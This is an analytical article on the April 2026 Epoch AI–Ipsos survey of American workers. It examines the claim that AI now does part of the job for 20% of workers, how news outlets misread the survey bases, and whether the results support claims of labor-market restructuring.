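# How the April 2026 Epoch AI–Ipsos survey on AI and job tasks was read

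## What was known about AI at work before March 2026

In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, and Ipsos, a polling company, published a survey of 2,021 adults in the United States about their use of artificial intelligence (AI), mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini. Among respondents who had a job and had used an AI service in the past week, 20% said that AI now handles tasks they used to do themselves, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026). NBC News reported this as a finding about full-time employees in general, and the policy expert Nicholas Miailhe called it labor market restructuring in real time. *One in five American workers see job tasks replaced by automation*, an article on the technology site Techstrong.ai, also suggested that the labor market may be restructuring faster than policymakers had expected. The Washington Informer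 cited the survey as showing that AI is changing people's job responsibilities.

Someone whose job now contains different tasks still has the job and the wage, while restructuring means a lasting change in which jobs exist, how many people hold them and what they pay. How far the 20% supports a claim of changed tasks or of restructuring depends a good deal on who answered the question and how the pollsters worded it. Those two factors also explain most of the apparent disagreement among earlier surveys.

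Epoch AI started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, they thought the industry needed more evidence and less hype, and they turned the group into an organization after a 2022 paper on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Epoch AI runs databases of chips, models and data centers, tests new AI systems, and polls researchers and the general public. Most of its money comes from donors, above all the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Our funding* also lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and discloses that the organization keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It does not lobby or recommend policies. The concern that Epoch AI might gain from large numbers about AI seems manageable here, since the respondents came from Ipsos'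 standing panel and anyone can download the individual answers from Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) and recalculate the results.

Ipsos is a commercial company, founded in France in 1975, with nearly 20,000 employees in 90 markets.

### Tasks, jobs and employment

A job is made up of many tasks, and AI can take over one while the worker keeps doing the others. If AI starts writing an insurance clerk's summaries of letters, for example, the clerk might still phone customers and keep the records up to date. This is called task replacement. New tasks are work that someone has started doing and would not have done without AI. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) calls task replacement "task automation" and the addition of new tasks "task augmentation". In its examples, an employee automates a task by having AI summarize a document instead of reading it, and adds a task by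 taking on a data analysis that would normally require knowing how to code, though the same person can do both.

Real cases are harder to classify. *How Americans are using AI at work*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes several workers. Andrea Tanzi, an investment banker in New York, uses AI every day to digest documents and data sets that would otherwise take hours to review. By Epoch AI's example, this is task replacement, though Tanzi is still a banker. Gene Walinski, who works in the electrical department of a Home Depot store in Florida, consults an AI assistant on his phone about once an hour, when customers ask about supplies he does not know well. This may be a new task, or a better way of doing the old task of answering customers. Joyce Hatzidakis, an art teacher in California, writes a rough note to parents, has a chatbot fix the tone, and rereads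 the result. Two teachers who do this could easily give a pollster different answers about whether AI has taken over part of their work.

Inferring effects on employment from effects on tasks is harder still. Suppose five clerks each spend one day of a five-day week on summaries, and AI takes over the summaries. The employer gains five working days a week, the equivalent of one full-time post. It can cut a post, or keep all five clerks and have them handle more claims. Either way, the clerks who remain would truthfully tell a pollster that AI now does some of their former work. A clerk who lost the job and has not found another would not be asked if the pollster surveys only people in work. So a figure for task replacement among the employed is compatible with no job loss and with a fair amount of it. Epoch AI made this distinction in an August 2026 follow-up, *One in five workers delegate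 work to AI*, remarking that replacing tasks does not necessarily displace workers.

### What AI could do and what people use it for

Much of the earlier research on AI and jobs estimated exposure without surveying workers. Exposure means how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) made an influential early estimate for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It treated exposure as a stand-in for potential economic impact, "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". A high score is therefore compatible with workers getting twice as much done or with employers no longer needing them. The paper added that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation, which also depends on costs, rules and habits.

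Actual use can look very different. Several clerical and office administration occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out. The AI company Anthropic tried to measure the gap by comparing what language models could do in theory with records of what people do with its chatbot Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*, models could in theory speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, while real use affected 33%. (Records from one company's chatbot miss whatever people do with the others, so the true gap may well be smaller.)

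Forecasts of which jobs are exposed to AI cannot confirm or refute the disputed 20%, because that figure comes from workers' accounts of what has already happened to their own tasks.

### Panels, bases and margins of error

How well a couple of thousand people represent a country depends on how the pollster found them. Ipsos used its KnowledgePanel, a probability panel whose members it recruits by random sampling. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025) describes the procedure. The company draws random addresses from the US Postal Service's list of residences, mails invitations with a dollar in cash, and telephones some of the households that do not respond. It gives households without internet access a free tablet and a data plan. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel* stresses that nobody can join uninvited.

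This matters more for AI than for most subjects. The 2025 memorandum cites 2011 research that found members of volunteer online panels more inclined than the general population to try new products before other people do. That inclination would directly affect the results of a poll about a new technology.

Random invitations do not remove the problem entirely, since people can decline them. Ipsos checks for the resulting bias by comparing its panel, now about 60,000 people in 52,000 households, with official statistics. In *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel*, Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues (2026), who work for Ipsos, found an average difference of about 2.2 percentage points under the company's current method. Their benchmarks covered topics such as housing, cars, health and volunteering. The result is reassuring about the panel in general, but it doesn't show much about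 whether members use AI more or less than other people.

Every percentage also has a base, the group of respondents who were asked the question. If 20 people in an office of 40 use AI, and 4 of those users report that AI has taken over a task, that is 20% of the AI users but 10% of the office. A headline that applied the 20% to the whole office would double the actual share.

The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from random sampling. For a simple random sample of n people, if a share p gives a particular answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is widest when p is one half, and for 2,021 people it is then 2.2 percentage points, the same as the margin Ipsos states for its full sample. For 500 people it would be 4.4 points, so a question put to only part of the sample has a wider margin. The margin does not cover errors that arise when respondents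 misunderstand a question or when the group behind a percentage is mislabeled.

### A fifth of workers, or half of them

By the end of 2025, there were two credible estimates of the share of Americans who use AI at work, and one was more than twice the other.

The lower figure appeared in Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* (2025). Pew, a nonpartisan research organization, surveyed 8,750 adults on 2–8 September 2025 and analyzed answers from the 5,010 who had a single job or a main one. In the questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2025), Pew first explained that AI can collect data, make decisions and complete tasks in the workplace, and asked how much people had heard about this. It then asked those who had heard at least a little to think about the tasks in their job and answer: "how much of your work is done with AI?" The full results (Pew Research Center,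 2025) also include answers from October 2024.

| Share of work done with AI | October 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most | 2% | 2% |
| Some | 14% | 19% |
| Not much | 24% | 27% |
| None | 40% | 38% |
| Not sure | 3% | 3% |
| Had not heard of AI use at work | 17% | 12% |

The published 21% counts workers who answered "all", "most" or "some", and is up from 16% a year earlier. It is a share of all 5,010 workers, including the 12% who were not asked the question because they had heard nothing about AI at work. Among the 4,581 workers who were asked, the share was 23%, only two points higher because so few workers were not asked.

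Nearly all the growth was in workers who said AI did "some" of their work. Among workers with at least a bachelor's degree, the share who said AI did at least some of their work rose from 20% to 28%. Among other workers it rose from 13% to 16%, a smaller increase that Pew Research Center still found statistically significant. Workers' own estimates also showed a gap between exposure and use. Of those who said that AI did not much or none of their work, or who had not heard of its use in the workplace, 36% thought AI could do at least some of their work.

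The higher estimate came from the polling company Gallup, which surveyed 22,368 employed adults between 30 October and 13 November 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* reported that 46% of them used AI at work at least a few times a year. *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, Gallup's own account by Kemp, reported that 12% of employees used AI daily, 26% used it at least a few times a week (including the daily users), and 49% never used it in their role. When Gallup first asked, in 2023, 21% had used AI at least occasionally.

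The timing of the surveys cannot explain the difference, because Gallup was also in the field on 5–19 August 2025, a few weeks before Pew, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reported 45% for that wave. The samples are too large for chance to explain it, and both organizations recruit their panels by random sampling. The populations differ a little, but hardly enough to double a percentage. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* describes its respondents as people who work for organizations, whereas Pew's definition of work for pay includes the self-employed.

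Gallup and Pew ask different questions. Gallup asks how often people use AI and counts anyone who uses it at least a few times a year, while Pew asks how much of their work is done with AI and counts only workers who answer at least "some". An accountant who asks a chatbot to polish a difficult letter once every three months would be a user in Gallup's figures, but would answer "not much", or perhaps "none", to Pew and be counted as a non-user.

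Adding Pew's "not much" group to its 21% gives 48%, very close to Gallup's 46%. The match is limited evidence, because nobody knows whether the same kinds of people make up both totals, and "not much" can be a polite way of saying no. Pew's October 2024 survey gives better evidence of how wording affects the figure, because the same sample answered both questions. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025) reports that 16% of the 5,273 workers said at least some of their work was done with AI, while 31% had used an AI chatbot for work, even if only rarely. The looser question produced nearly double the figure, even though it covered only chatbots.

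The adoption rate, the share of workers who use AI in their jobs, depends on how much use counts as adoption. In late 2025 it was 12%, 21%, 26% or 46%, depending on the threshold. (By August 2026 Gallup's broadest figure had reached 53%.) Use also varied by industry, type of job and seniority. In Gallup's fall wave, 77% of employees in technology used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 33% in retail. The share was 66% in jobs that people could do from home and 32% in other jobs. Kemp also found more use among leaders (69%) than among employees without managerial duties (40%). Any later question put only to AI users will therefore reach a group with a larger share of office workers and leaders than the workforce as a whole.

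Neither adoption rate shows what happened to the tasks. AI has largely taken over Tanzi's document reviews, while Walinski still answers questions about electrical supplies himself. Both tasks could count as work "done with AI" in Pew's sense, and Gallup would count both men as daily users. Pew's published questions also covered how much of the work AI could do. In other 2025 surveys, Gallup asked what people used AI for and whether they expected to lose their jobs. About four in ten AI users used it to consolidate information, and about as many used it to generate ideas. Half of employees thought it "not at all likely" that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their job within five years, down from about six in ten in 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

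These questions covered workers' present habits and their fears for the next five years. They did not establish whether AI had already taken over something a worker used to do, or whether the worker was now doing something that would not have been possible before.

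## March 2026: what the survey asked and what workers answered

Epoch AI and Ipsos put both questions to American workers in the first week of March 2026. Ipsos (2026) published the answers in a topline, a document that lists each survey question with its results and the number of people asked. Among employed AI users, 20% said AI now did part of their job, and 15% said they had started new tasks because of it. Employed AI users were people with a full-time or part-time job who had used an AI service in the past week. They made up 719 of the 2,021 adults in the sample, so nearly two-thirds of the sample were not asked either question.

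### The sample and the dates

In 2025 Epoch AI worked with Blue Rose Research, which adjusted its results to represent registered voters, according to Epoch AI's notes on that polling. The March 2026 survey was meant to represent all adults. Ipsos drew the sample from KnowledgePanel and ran the survey only in English, though it offered both English and Spanish for another study, *American workers assess AI impact*. People who speak mainly Spanish are therefore probably underrepresented among the March respondents, even though the weighting corrects for the overall number of Hispanic adults.

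Ipsos weighted the responses so that people from groups underrepresented in the sample count for slightly more than one person each, and people from overrepresented groups count for slightly less. It weighted by gender and age, race and ethnicity, region, metropolitan status, education, household income, 2024 vote and party identification. The demographic targets came from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey. Ipsos did not weight by employment or occupation, so how closely the sample matches the actual mix of workers depends on the panel and the weights for education and income.

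Uneven weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Epoch AI measures the loss with the Kish effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each respondent's weight. If all the weights are equal, this equals the number of respondents. Ipsos reports a design effect (the actual size divided by the effective size) of 1.02, so the 2,021 respondents carry about as much information as 1,980 equally weighted ones. The sample therefore closely resembled the adult population before Ipsos weighted it.

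The margin of error for the full sample is 2.2 percentage points. The 20% figure is based on 719 people and has a margin of 2.9 points, so the range is roughly 17% to 23%. The intervals in the charts on Epoch AI's data page look narrower only because they are 90% intervals, while Ipsos uses 95%.

The published dates of the survey conflict. Epoch AI gives 3–5 March, and the topline gives 3–6 March. Ipsos's press release originally gave 3–6 April, which the company later changed to March. April can't be right for this sample. In an analysis of how many people use the chatbot Claude, Epoch AI (2026) lists three waves of polling: 2,021 people on 3–5 March, 2,028 on 13–15 March and 1,020 on 3–5 April. Perhaps someone at Ipsos confused the first wave with the third. Whether the survey ended on 5 or 6 March doesn't affect how the results should be read.

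### From 2,021 adults to 719 workers

The survey first asked which of a list of AI services people had used in the past week. The most used were ChatGPT (31%), Google Gemini (21%) and Microsoft Copilot (11%), while 49% had used none. Later questions went to smaller and smaller groups.

| Group | People | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 2,021 | Adults in the United States |
| AI users | 1,032 | Had used an AI service in the past week |
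| Employed AI users | 719 | Had also a full-time or part-time job |
| AI work users | 373 | Had also used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes |

(The topline prints unweighted counts and weighted percentages. That is why 1,032 people are 51% of the sample, while Ipsos reports that 50% of Americans had used AI.)

The 719 respondents counted as AI users could include workers who had done little more than search the web. Ipsos asked 264 of the people who had used Gemini how they had come across it, and 47% had seen an AI-generated summary or answer at the top of a Google search. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so many of that 47% may also have typed questions to the chatbot. But the count would have left out an engineer who had relied on AI throughout February and took the first week of March off.

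The published questionnaire has no question about employment. For the October 2026 wave, Epoch AI took employment status from Ipsos's profile of each panel member, and counted both full-time and part-time workers as employed. The March survey presumably used the same method. A profile can be out of date, so someone who had lost a job shortly before the survey might still have been asked about that job.

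The list of services also contained a fake one, "Clarity AI", to catch people who were clicking without reading. Epoch AI removed 25 respondents from the first March wave because they claimed to have used it or to subscribe to it. Ipsos left them in the topline. If all 25 were employed AI users who answered yes, removing them would lower the 20% result to 17%. The real effect must be a good deal smaller, since some of the 25 probably had no job and some surely answered no.

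### The wording of the two questions

On task replacement, Ipsos asked the 719 workers whether there were parts of their job "that you used to do yourself that an AI service now does for you". It then asked whether they had "started doing new tasks at work that you wouldn't have done without AI services".

| Answer | AI now does part of the job | New tasks because of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 15% |
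| No | 74% | 79% |
| Not sure | 6% | 6% |

About three-quarters of employed AI users had not handed any part of their job to AI, as far as they could tell. If everyone who was unsure had said yes, the share saying yes would have risen from 20% to 26%.

"Parts of your job" could mean a task of any size. A manager who no longer types up the minutes of a weekly meeting could answer yes, and so could a translator who now only corrects machine translations. Each adds one person to the 20%, though the translator has much more reason to worry. The question also sets no period, so the change might have happened the month before or in 2023. Ipsos did not ask those who said yes how many hours the task had taken, what they did with the time, or whether their employer had cut anyone's pay or job.

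The wording could also lead to an undercount. If an employer installs an AI system that answers the phone, a receptionist loses a large part of the job but would see the question only if they had used an AI service that week. Even then, they might not think of the phone system as a service that "does" something "for you". The survey is much better suited to finding tasks that workers handed to a chatbot than tasks that an employer took away. It also misses work that AI took over from a colleague, because the question covers only what respondents used to do themselves. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports on a July survey that covered such work separately.

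The question about new tasks is harder to answer because people have to imagine what they would be doing if AI services did not exist. For example, an office worker who has started analyzing sales data with a chatbot might, without it, have learned to do this in a spreadsheet. Still, respondents were no more likely to be unsure about new tasks than about replaced ones.

Epoch AI did not collect detailed examples of the tasks the 20% had in mind, but the topline offers some hints. Among AI users, 80% had ever used an AI service to look up information or recommendations, 59% to write or edit text, 41% to summarize or analyze a long document or webpage, and 37% to do technical work such as programming or data analysis. These figures include personal use, and they come from all 1,032 AI users, including those without a job. Only 9% had ever used a system that completes tasks autonomously, compared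 with 75% who had typed a question or prompt. So in most cases, the AI that "now does" part of someone's job was probably a chatbot that the worker still had to instruct.

In August 2026, Epoch AI removed the industry and occupation columns from the downloadable file of individual answers, which made it harder to find out which occupations the yes answers came from.

### Why Epoch AI reported 27%

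Epoch AI reported on 9 April that AI had replaced existing tasks for 27% of the 373 respondents who used AI for work and created new ones for 21%. These figures differ from others based on the same two survey questions because Epoch AI counted only those users.

Epoch AI formed this group by combining the employed AI users who had used AI mostly for work in the past week (26%) with those who had used it about equally for work and personal purposes (25%). Another 46% had used it mostly for "personal stuff", and 2% were not sure. Combining the two groups is reasonable for a report on AI at work, and the higher percentages are to be expected from people who use AI more for their jobs. But with 373 people, the margin of error for the 27% grows to about 4.5 points.

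The narrower base also leaves out about 43 people who said yes. Twenty percent of all 719 employed AI users is about 144 people, while 27% of the 373 in the narrower group is about 101. The rest were among the 346 users outside the group, so roughly one in eight of those users had also handed part of their job to AI. These figures are approximate because they apply weighted percentages to unweighted counts. People who use a chatbot mostly for personal tasks can still have it do some of their work, such as writing a weekly sales report.

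Epoch AI's report also shows roughly how far the two changes overlapped. Most of the AI work users who reported task replacement had not taken on new tasks, and nearly half of those with new tasks reported no replacement. If "nearly half" of the 21% with new tasks is about 10 percentage points, then about 11% of AI work users reported both changes, 16% reported only replacement, and 10% reported only new tasks. Around 37% would then have noticed at least one change, and the rest, well over half, would have noticed neither or been unsure.

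### About 11% of all workers

None of the published percentages is a share of all workers. Calculating one requires knowing how many of the 2,021 respondents had a job, and the topline does not give that number. In July, Ipsos (2026) screened 1,747 adults from the same panel and found that 1,106, or 63%, had a job. As a rough estimate, the March sample would have contained about 1,280 workers at that rate, and the 144 who said that AI now did part of their job would be about 11% of them. By the same method, about 8% of all workers had started new tasks because of AI.

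The estimate does not depend much on the employment rate borrowed from July. If the share of respondents with a job in March was five points higher or lower, the estimate would still be between 10% and 12%. Sampling error adds nearly two points of uncertainty in either direction.

A bigger assumption is that the roughly 560 workers who had not used AI in the past week would all have answered no. Some, such as the engineer on holiday, would surely have said yes. But for the total to reach 20%, about 112 of them would have had to say yes. That is one in five, the same rate as among workers who had used AI that week, and such a high rate seems implausible among those who had not.

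NBC News presented the 20% as a share of all full-time employees. If 20% of all workers had lost part of their job to AI, and all of them had used AI that week, about 256 of the 719 employed AI users, or 36%, would have had to say yes, but only 20% did.

### Light use, often on workers' own accounts

Most people who used AI in March 2026 did not use it much. Ipsos asked them about the day in the past week when they had used it most. On that day, 62% used it only for one or two quick tasks, 32% used it several times, and 6% used it repeatedly or relied on it heavily. Over the whole week, 34% used it on a single day and 16% on six or seven days. These figures cover all 1,032 AI users, including those without a job, and those with a job may well have used it more. Still, with so much light use, many of the "parts" of jobs that AI replaced were probably small.

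This describes early March and went out of date quickly. Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. (The March figure agrees with the topline, since 16% of the half of adults who used AI is 8%.)

Employed AI users with paid subscriptions were more likely than those on free versions to use AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes. According to Epoch AI, the share was 38% among users of free versions, 58% among people who paid for their own subscription, and 76% among those whose employer provided one. Epoch AI suggests two explanations without choosing between them. Employers may introduce AI at work by providing subscriptions, or workers may reach the limits of the free versions and then pay for a subscription or ask their employer to.

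The topline has a little evidence on both. In the full sample, 10% of adults had a Microsoft Copilot subscription through their employer or school, compared with 3% for ChatGPT. Epoch AI attributes Copilot's lead to its being bundled with Microsoft 365, the office software that many workplaces already have. That would fit the first explanation, although an employer that renews its office software has not necessarily decided anything about AI. On limits, 39% of AI users said that a service prompted them at least once or twice a month to upgrade to a paid plan. Many people therefore had a reason to ask for a subscription, but the survey did not establish how many did.

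Ipsos also asked who paid for or provided the service that the 373 AI work users used for work. Half used only a personal subscription or no subscription, 33% used only a service from their employer, and 11% used both. This matters for the claim of restructuring because an employer that was reorganizing jobs around AI would normally supply the AI. In total, 44% had a service from their employer. For the half who didn't, it seems more likely that workers had found a quicker way to do something and started using it, possibly without telling anyone.

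### How Epoch AI and Ipsos summarized the results

Epoch AI titled its report after the finding that half of employed AI users now used AI for work. The report cited this alongside Pew's finding that about one in five workers used AI in their jobs, but warned that the two were not directly comparable. Epoch AI's percentage covers only employed AI users, while Pew's covers all workers. The half who used AI for work were 373 people, or about 29% of the estimated 1,280 workers in the sample. That is much closer to Pew's 21%, and to Gallup's 26% for use at least a few times a week.

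Epoch AI wrote that AI had "replaced" existing tasks for 27% of employed AI work users. Ipsos had asked about parts of a job that AI "does for you", and a worker who edits an AI draft every morning might agree that AI does part of the job without agreeing that it has replaced a task. Epoch AI called the results a nationally representative snapshot of how AI was reshaping work "at the task level". The results represent only people who already used AI a good deal for work, but Epoch AI named this group each time it gave the percentages in its report. It made no claim there about job loss. It concluded that any broader effects on the workforce would build up from individual changes in how people work, and that these changes were worth tracking.

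Ipsos followed with a press release on 13 April. It correctly gave the 20% and 15% figures as shares of employed AI users, and described AI as automating some tasks while enabling workers to take on others. Its wording was loose in two places. It said the 15% had taken on "new responsibilities", which sounds more like a promotion than the questionnaire's "new tasks". It also said that 51% used AI "at least partly" for work, but that figure covered only those who used it at least as much for work as for personal purposes. The share who used it at least partly for work must have been higher, since people who used AI mostly for personal purposes could also have used it occasionally for work.

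## 9 April 2026: the NBC News report and Miailhe's claim of restructuring

NBC News ran an exclusive on the survey on 9 April 2026, the day Epoch AI published its own report. NBC reported that AI had replaced work for 20% of full-time employees. That number isn't in Epoch AI's report, which instead gave 27% for AI work users. It matches the topline's figure for employed AI users, so NBC probably got it from the topline, directly or secondhand, and "employed AI users" became "full-time employees" along the way. Wilkins's article on the technology site Futurism, *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work for 20 Percent*, used the same label for the companion figure, reporting that 15% of full-time workers had new tasks because of AI.

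Caroline Falkman Olsson of Epoch AI, identified as research lead in *Study Finds 1 in 5 Workers Say AI Has Replaced Part* (McCann, 2026), told NBC that "we do see augmentation and automation effects" in what people report about their AI use. Olsson did not rank either effect above the other in that remark or make any claim about lost jobs. *One in five American workers see job tasks replaced by automation* also paraphrases Olsson's view that the shift in the nature of work needed more detailed study. That seems about right, since the survey had collected no detailed examples of the tasks.

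Miailhe went much further, telling NBC that once a fifth of workers report that AI is "replacing parts of their job", it makes sense to speak of "labor market restructuring" in real time. He added that replacement seemed to be outpacing augmentation, and that the policy window for shaping AI's effect on work "is probably closing faster than most governments realize".

His first name is Nicolas, although Techstrong.ai printed "Nicholas" and Futurism "Nichols". Futurism also placed him at the "Global Policy on Artificial Intelligence", which looks like a mistake for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative. The OECD profile *Nicolas Miailhe* lists him as an appointed expert to GPAI and several other bodies. His main post is chief executive of PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up he co-founded that tests advanced AI systems for safety. Before that, he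 spent a decade running The Future Society, an AI policy think tank he started at Harvard in 2014. He knows AI governance well, but his career has not been in labor economics, so his claim about the labor market has to rest on the evidence he cites for it.

One in five workers say AI is replacing parts of their job, and Miailhe considers this enough to speak of a restructuring. Miailhe finds the restructuring worrying because replacement is ahead of augmentation, and warns that governments have less time to act than they think. That warning could be right even if the claim of restructuring is wrong, since governments could be running out of time before anyone has restructured anything.

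### Which workers, and which Americans

Miailhe referred to workers and NBC to full-time workers, but Ipsos put the question only to the 719 employed AI users, some of whom worked part time.

Someone at Epoch AI or NBC may have made a separate breakdown for full-time workers from the individual answers. That breakdown would still cover only AI users, because Ipsos asked nobody else, and the yes answers would still fall well short of 20% of all full-time workers. If, for illustration, 600 of the 719 worked full time and, in the most favorable case, gave all of the roughly 144 yes answers, then 24% of full-time AI users would have said yes. About 56% of all workers in the sample had used AI that week (719 of an estimated 1,280). At that rate, the 600 would represent about 1,070 full-time workers, and the 144 would be 13% of those. To reach 20%, about 83% of full-time workers would need to have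 used AI that week. The real share is probably close to the estimate of about 11% for all workers.

Miailhe named no threshold at which a restructuring begins, so it is hard to say that one in five passes it and one in nine does not. In a country with roughly 160 million workers, 11% is still more than 17 million people. The correction does remove the impression that the change had already reached a fifth of the whole workforce, including people who never use a chatbot.

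Renan Araujo, an AI policy researcher who also commented on the survey, made the same mistake about AI agents, systems that carry out an assigned task on their own. Araujo spoke of "One in 12 Americans" using them. In Ipsos' topline, 9% of the 1,032 AI users had used a system that "autonomously completed tasks". Since about half of adults had used AI that week, that is between 4% and 5% of adults, or roughly one in 22. One in 12 is 8.3% rather than 9%, so Araujo may have worked from Epoch AI's version of the data, which leaves out the respondents who claimed to use the fake service.

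Some of the other 989 respondents may have tried an agent before, but Ipsos didn't ask them. For Araujo's figure to hold for all adults, about 75 of them, or nearly 8%, would need to have done so. That is hard to believe, because it is almost the same rate as among people who had used AI in the past week.

The question also covered any past use of such a system, so the 9% would include someone who let an agent book a restaurant table once in 2025 and never used one again. And respondents had to decide for themselves what "autonomously" meant. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many Americans were using agents in March 2026, at work or anywhere else.

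This matters for Miailhe's claim of restructuring because an agent could more plausibly replace a worker than a chatbot could. When a chatbot drafts a letter, somebody still has to request it, check it and send it. If one adult in 12 had been handing whole tasks to agents, his claim would have had a stronger basis.

### Replacing a worker's task, or doing it for the worker

Miailhe said that AI is "replacing" parts of jobs, whereas Ipsos had asked about parts of the job that an AI service "now does for you". Both descriptions can fit the same event, but they imply different things about who is in charge. A manager who hands typing to a new assistant could truthfully say that the assistant now does part of the job, but few people would say that the assistant is replacing part of the manager.

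The effect on the labor market depends largely on who decided to use the AI and who gets the time it saves. A worker who starts using a chatbot for the weekly report may finish early, do the report more carefully or take on something else, and the employer may never find out. If the employer introduces the AI, it can plan on needing fewer hours of work. In March, half of the people who used AI for work had no AI service from their employer, so a fair number of the yes answers probably describe workers who delegated tasks on their own initiative.

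In Miailhe's defense, delegation can turn into replacement once the employer notices. A manager who learns that the whole team drafts its reports with a chatbot also learns that the team needs fewer hours for them. The difference between the two also shrinks when the delegated task is most of the job, as it can be for a translator. But most cases were probably not like the translator's, since Epoch AI found in July that AI rarely did most or all of a task. "Replacing parts of their job" is an acceptable summary of the answers if "parts" can be small and readers don't take "replacing" to mean something the employer did.

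### From changed tasks to a restructured labor market

Ipsos asked nothing about pay, hours, hiring or dismissals, so the survey contains no direct evidence of a restructuring, and Miailhe had to infer one. The best argument for his inference is that tasks change before jobs do, so anyone who waits for the job figures will notice the restructuring late.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to administrative records of pay and hours. They found that most employers in exposed occupations had launched chatbot initiatives and that new AI-related tasks were widespread. To measure effects on earnings and recorded hours, they used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, they found no effect on either, for individual workers or for whole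 workplaces, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%.

Employers had rearranged tasks and created new ones, such as overseeing AI and integrating it into other systems. Some adopters had moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful, but too few did so to affect average earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that technology reshapes work well before the change is visible in earnings or hours.

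That supports the order of events Miailhe's claim depends on, but it fits badly with "in real time". The Danish records show two years of widespread change in tasks with no measurable change in earnings or hours. Anyone who had announced a restructuring of the Danish labor market at the start of those two years because tasks had changed would have been wrong for the whole period on these two outcomes, the ones the researchers could measure best. The null result is good evidence about early chatbots but weaker evidence about what came next, because the two years ended in late 2024 and the AI systems of 2026 can do far more. Denmark's labor market also differs from that of the United States.

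A second argument for Miailhe's reading is that a restructuring could happen without anyone losing a job. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 clerks leave in a normal year. If AI takes over a tenth of the work and the company doesn't replace those 10, it will have 90 clerks a year later without having dismissed anyone. The people it would have hired will be working elsewhere or still looking, and they will have no lost task to report. Occupations could shrink this way for years while surveys of workers recorded only changed tasks.

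Roughly the same pattern as in the example of the clerks, with reorganized tasks, weaker hiring and few extra layoffs, may have been appearing in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), by the Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo, matched workers in the government's monthly household survey to measures of how exposed their occupations were to AI and how often job advertisements asked for AI skills. It found that after language models arrived, workers in highly exposed occupations changed activities within the same job more often, relative to other workers. Where both measures were high, unemployed workers' chances of finding a job also fell more than other people's. Rates of job loss changed in much the same way in every group.

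The paper came out in July, three months after Miailhe spoke, and supports his claim better than anything in the survey. But the economists measured exposure and adoption by occupation and industry, so they could not observe whether a particular unemployed person had missed out on a job because of AI. They also noted recent signs of recovery in hiring among the most affected workers, and suggested that employers' uncertainty about the economy and about AI may have held hiring back. If so, some of the weakness might be temporary rather than part of a lasting restructuring.

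The 20% figure shows that some people have handed tasks to AI, without which there could hardly have been a restructuring through changed tasks. But the figure is about equally likely whether a company stopped hiring clerks or kept all 100 and handled more claims, so it gives little reason to prefer either explanation. Only data on hiring, employment and pay can separate the two, and those data also have gaps. In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, an August issue brief from the research organization Equitable Growth, Beech (2026) judged that existing federal sources could not yet show conclusively whether AI was driving changes in the labor market.

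### Whether replacement outpaced augmentation

Miailhe's comparison of replaced and new tasks can be made for two groups. Among all employed AI users, 20% said AI had replaced some of their tasks and 15% said it had created new ones. Among those who use AI for work, the shares were 27% and 21%. Gaps of five or six points could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

The same people answered both questions, so anyone who said yes to both adds one to each side and leaves the gap unchanged. The gap comes only from people who reported one change without the other. For people who use AI for work, Epoch AI's remarks about the overlap give roughly the following split.

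| AI work users | New tasks | No new tasks, or not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI now does part of the job | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| It does not, or not sure | 10% | 63% | 73% |
| Total | 21% | 79% | 100% |

The gap is 16% minus 10%, or 6 points. If b is the share who reported only replacement, c the share who reported only new tasks, and n the number of people, the 95% margin for the gap is 1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n). With b = 0.16, c = 0.10 and n = 373, the margin is 5.1 points, so the true gap is probably between 1 and 11 points. Treating the two percentages as if they came from separate samples would give a margin of 6.1 points and the wrong impression that the gap might well be zero. Rounding adds a little doubt, since the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 5 to 7 points.

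The larger group gives firmer evidence. Nobody has published the overlap for all 719 employed AI users, but it must include the roughly 41 AI work users who said yes to both, nearly 6% of the 719. At most about 14% therefore reported only replacement and 9% only new tasks, which puts the margin of error on the gap at no more than about 3.5 points. The 5-point gap is thus unlikely to be due to chance, and Miailhe was right that more AI users reported replacement than reported new tasks.

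The survey can't show whether replacement was "outpacing" augmentation, because that is a claim about speed. Ipsos asked each question once, and neither question specified a time period. If 18% of employed AI users had reported replacement a year earlier and 5% had reported new tasks, the same March results would mean that new tasks were growing much faster. Comparing the two rates would require at least two waves with the same wording.

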